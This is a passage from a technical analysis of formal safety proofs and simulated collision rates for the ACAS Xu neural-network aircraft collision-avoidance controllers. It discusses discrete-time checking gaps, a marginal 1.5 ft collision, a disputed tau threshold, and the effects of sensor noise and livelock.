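Both studies assume a straight-flying intruder and perfect sensors and turns. Their control periods differ, which would matter even if the starting states matched. In the edge-of-range collision, the networks advise strong right, weak right, strong right and weak right in four successive seconds, about 20 seconds before the NMAC. A controller that runs every two seconds can't produce that sequence. A certificate for two-second control therefore doesn't apply to one-second control, though the wide margins in the ten encounters probably wouldn't disappear.

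Both results can therefore be correct. The networks avoid the intruder in ten chosen encounters at ten pairs of speeds, and they fail in some encounters at other speeds.

### What can happen between two checks

Many analyses check the distance between the aircraft only at fixed moments. Suppose the aircraft are at the same altitude, move at a relative speed v and would pass each other at a distance d of less than 500 ft. In the ownship's frame of reference, the intruder crosses a circle with a radius of 500 ft, and the time it spends inside is

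t = 2√(500² − d²) / v

The longest possible crossing, through the centre, is 1,000 ft. At the maximum closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, that takes the intruder 0.42 seconds. If the checks are one second apart and fall at random moments, there is a 42 percent chance that one detects this NMAC. The chance is lower for paths farther from the centre.

A simulation or proof can still exclude an NMAC between checks if the aircraft are far enough apart at every check. The moment of closest approach is never more than half a second from a check, and in half a second the intruder moves v/2. By Pythagoras, the distance at that check is then at most

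√(500² + (v/2)²)

At 2,400 ft/s, this is √(500² + 1,200²) = 1,300 ft. So if the aircraft are more than 1,300 ft apart at every check, no NMAC can have happened between checks. The formula assumes straight relative motion, but even a strong turn at full speed bends the ownship's path by only about 8 ft in one second.

| Relative speed | Longest time inside the circle | NMACs caught by checking once a second | Separation at each check that excludes an NMAC |
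|---|---|---|---|
| 385 ft/s | 2.6 s | 97% | 536 ft |
| 1,000 ft/s | 1.0 s | 79% | 707 ft |
| 2,400 ft/s | 0.42 s | 33% | 1,300 ft |

The third column assumes that the intruders' paths are spread evenly across the circle.

Infrequent checks can miss NMACs but can't create false ones, because two aircraft that are 254 ft apart at a check really are that close. The four confirmed collisions are therefore unaffected, but collision rates may be too low, and safety proofs rule out NMACs only at the moments checked. In Bak and Tran's random in-plane simulations, the relative speed in the collisions was typically around 1,000 ft/s. If those simulations checked once a second, as their proofs do, they probably missed about a fifth of the NMACs. The true rate would then be about 14 or 15 per million, rather than the 11.4 they found.

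#### Two proofs with the same gap

Clavière and colleagues call the method of the earlier HorizontalCAS proof "not totally sound" because it computes the reachable states only at separate instants. They are right about the method, but leaving out the times in between does not undermine the main HorizontalCAS result, because its guaranteed separation is almost twice the 536 ft needed at those speeds.

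The objection matters more for Bak and Tran's proof covering ownships above 1,000 ft/s. There the relative speed can reach 2,400 ft/s, and the proof excludes separations below 500 ft only at the checks. Two aircraft could be 1,200 ft apart at one check, pass through the same point half a second later and be 1,200 ft apart again at the next check. The proof doesn't rule this out, although nothing suggests that it happens.

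Bak and Tran say they chose discrete time to simplify the presentation, and that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the initial set and then proceeding in discrete steps as before. In a backward search, the initial set is the NMAC zone, so its radius would have to grow from 500 to about 1,300 ft at the highest speeds. Covering the larger circle on their 250 ft grid would take 112 squares instead of 16. The number of pieces would rise sevenfold to about 26 million, and the proof would take just under four hours instead of 32 minutes if the average time per piece stayed the same.

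That is feasible, but the proof could fail for a different reason. The larger circle also contains many harmless passes, such as one at 900 ft. The search might trace some of these back to a valid start and report them as candidates, and the analyst would have to replay each one with short time steps. Extending the proof with speeds fixed at 200 and 185 ft/s would be easier, since it would need only 50% more pieces and take about a minute and a half in total.

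Bak and Tran's collision check leaves a second gap for out-of-plane encounters, because it covers only the moment τ reaches zero. Aircraft that cross in altitude at 1,000 ft per minute stay within 100 ft of each other vertically for 12 seconds, and the horizontal distance could fall below 500 ft at any point during that time. The HorizontalCAS analysis includes such cases because it continues after τ reaches zero.

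Gaps of this kind pose little risk to the results for the ten certified encounters, at least in the NNV runs, because NNV computes the aircraft's positions in steps of 0.05 seconds. In the head-on case, the aircraft approach by only 60 ft per step.

### A collision that depends on 1.5 ft

The fast-ownship collision ends with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart, just inside the 500 ft limit. They were already separating by then. In the trace, they were 788 ft apart two seconds before τ reached zero and 477 ft apart one second before.

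The trace gives enough information to reconstruct the final second. The aircraft were closest, at about 420 ft, roughly half a second before τ reached zero, when they were still separated in altitude. By the time they lost vertical separation, they were moving apart at about 270 ft/s, so the NMAC would have lasted only about six thousandths of a second before they were 500 ft apart again.

A margin this small is sensitive to details that neither study would normally report. The ownship spends 63 seconds of the encounter in a weak right turn at 1.5 degrees per second. Changing that rate by 0.0001 degrees per second would move its final position by about 3 ft, or twice the margin. A different equation solver or a slightly different unit conversion could change the result from "collision" to "no collision" with no meaningful difference in how the networks behave.

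Nearby starting points may well lead to clearer collisions. If the networks gave the same advisories, moving the intruder's start by 100 ft in the right direction would reduce the final separation to about 400 ft. Anyone repeating the encounter should therefore try a group of neighbouring starts. If many of them end well inside the limit, the danger is real even if this exact start ends at 501 ft.

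#### Is the sixth value of τ 40 or 50 seconds?

The collision may also depend on the sixth value of τ. Bak and Tran list it as 50 seconds, and their trace implies the same value. The papers by Sheikhi and Bak and by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give 40 seconds.

With 40, the controller would make two of its network switches five seconds later, at 50 and 30 seconds instead of 55 and 35:

| τ (seconds) | Network in the trace | Network if the value is 40 |
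|---|---|---|
| 55 to 51 | Sixth | Seventh |
| 50 to 36 | Sixth | Sixth |
| 35 to 31 | Fifth | Sixth |
| 30 to 16 | Fifth | Fifth |

In the trace, the advisory is weak right in all ten seconds for which a different network would be used. If the replacement networks also advised weak right, the flight path would be identical and the NMAC would still occur. If they advised clear of conflict or strong right in just one of those seconds, the ownship's heading would differ by 1.5 degrees from then on. With the later advisories unchanged, its final position would shift by roughly 750 to 1,250 ft, which would probably be enough to avoid the NMAC.

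The trace gives some reason to expect the same advisories under the alternative rule. The seventh network had been advising weak right for 15 seconds when the controller switched away from it, and the sixth for 20 seconds. Each would only have to continue for five more seconds. But Bak and Tran do not report a run with 40, so we don't know whether the collision depends on the choice of rule. Someone with the released networks could settle this by replaying the encounter under both rules.

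The discrepancy does not affect the other three collisions or the ten certificates, because τ is zero throughout those encounters. It could affect the out-of-plane half of Bak and Tran's proofs and their out-of-plane collision rate. Two teams that report testing "the 45 networks" may therefore have tested slightly different controllers.

### Collision rates with noise and manoeuvring aircraft

A certificate for straight flight covers every starting state in a set, but only if the intruder flies straight and the sensors are exact. A collision rate from a more realistic simulation is an average over encounters in which those conditions fail. An NMAC in such a simulation doesn't refute the certificate, because the aircraft followed a path the certificate doesn't cover. Random encounters can also easily miss a small dangerous region, so a collision rate of zero doesn't confirm the certificate.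 For example, the higher collision rates against turning intruders come from the same 45 networks, but they don't count against a proof that assumes straight flight.

Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a simulation study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), differs from the certificates in almost every respect. It models each encounter as interacting agents, including the aircraft, their sensors, the avoidance systems and the pilots. Sensor errors have a fixed part and a part that changes at every time step, and pilots can respond late, weakly or not at all.

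The ACAS Xu in this study is the standardized system, which uses lookup tables to make decisions. It consists of 582 published algorithms and about 5 GB of table data, and it can give both horizontal and vertical advice. It also includes guidance for staying well clear of other aircraft, which applies earlier than the collision-avoidance advisories. The study therefore differs from the neural network studies on the first check, which is whether they use the same controller.

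Readers might still compare Stroeve's study with the proofs because the speeds are similar. Its unmanned aircraft fly at 110 or 130 knots (about 186 or 219 ft/s), close to the 200 and 185 ft/s in the HorizontalCAS proof and in Bak and Tran's 60.6-second proof. Stroeve found that strictly following the well-clear guidance can end in a "livelock", in which the aircraft keep manoeuvring but never get past each other. In one example, two aircraft fly at the same speed on courses that meet at 45 degrees. The remote pilot of one follows the guidance with a 12-second delay and never passes the other. A shorter delay doesn't solve the problem. A higher speed does, but it adds 10.6 km of flying.

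Livelock is a serious operational problem, but it isn't an NMAC. In the 45-degree livelock, the aircraft come no closer than 1.4 km (about 4,600 ft), more than nine times the NMAC distance. A proof that a controller avoids NMACs doesn't establish whether the aircraft reaches its destination. Livelock also depends on the return to a planned course, which the neural network studies leave out. Stroeve's remote pilot steers back toward the planned course whenever the guidance allows, which helps keep the cycle going. In the basic model for the 45 networks, the ownship has no planned course and flies straight when clear of conflict.

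*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) extends the ACAS Xu simulations to aircraft that manoeuvre both horizontally and vertically, where livelock can also occur.

Stroeve gives NMAC probabilities only for TCAS II (the version in current use) and ACAS Xa, so the study gives no collision rate for any version of ACAS Xu. Its results for crewed aircraft help explain why a noise-free result can't simply be adjusted for noise. Earlier validation studies often simulated an encounter once without sensor errors, then added a random altitude error to the final vertical separation. When Stroeve put the altitude errors into the simulation itself, the estimated NMAC probability for ACAS Xa was 63 percent higher in encounters with horizontal turns and 20 percent higher in those with changes in vertical speed.

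A small sensor error can change an advisory, which then changes the path the aircraft follow. In one ACAS Xa encounter, both aircraft are descending and only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, the system tells that pilot first to keep descending and then to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. With sensor errors, the system sometimes tells the pilot to descend faster instead, and an NMAC follows. The combined altitude error of the two aircraft has a standard deviation of only 76 ft, so adding it to the 1,376 ft separation would almost never have predicted this NMAC.

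The same caution applies to the safety proofs for the neural networks. If a proof guarantees 1,046 ft of separation with perfect sensors, we can't assume that a position error of 100 ft still leaves 946 ft, because the error might turn a left advisory into a right one. To claim safety with sensor noise, an analyst has to include the noise in the proof.

A noisy simulation can still help find errors in a certificate. When it produces an NMAC with the certified controller, the tester can replay the encounter from the same start with the sensor errors switched off and the intruder flying straight. If the NMAC recurs and the start lies inside the certified set, the certificate is wrong. If it doesn't recur, the noise or the intruder's manoeuvring contributed to it, and the encounter doesn't contradict the certificate.
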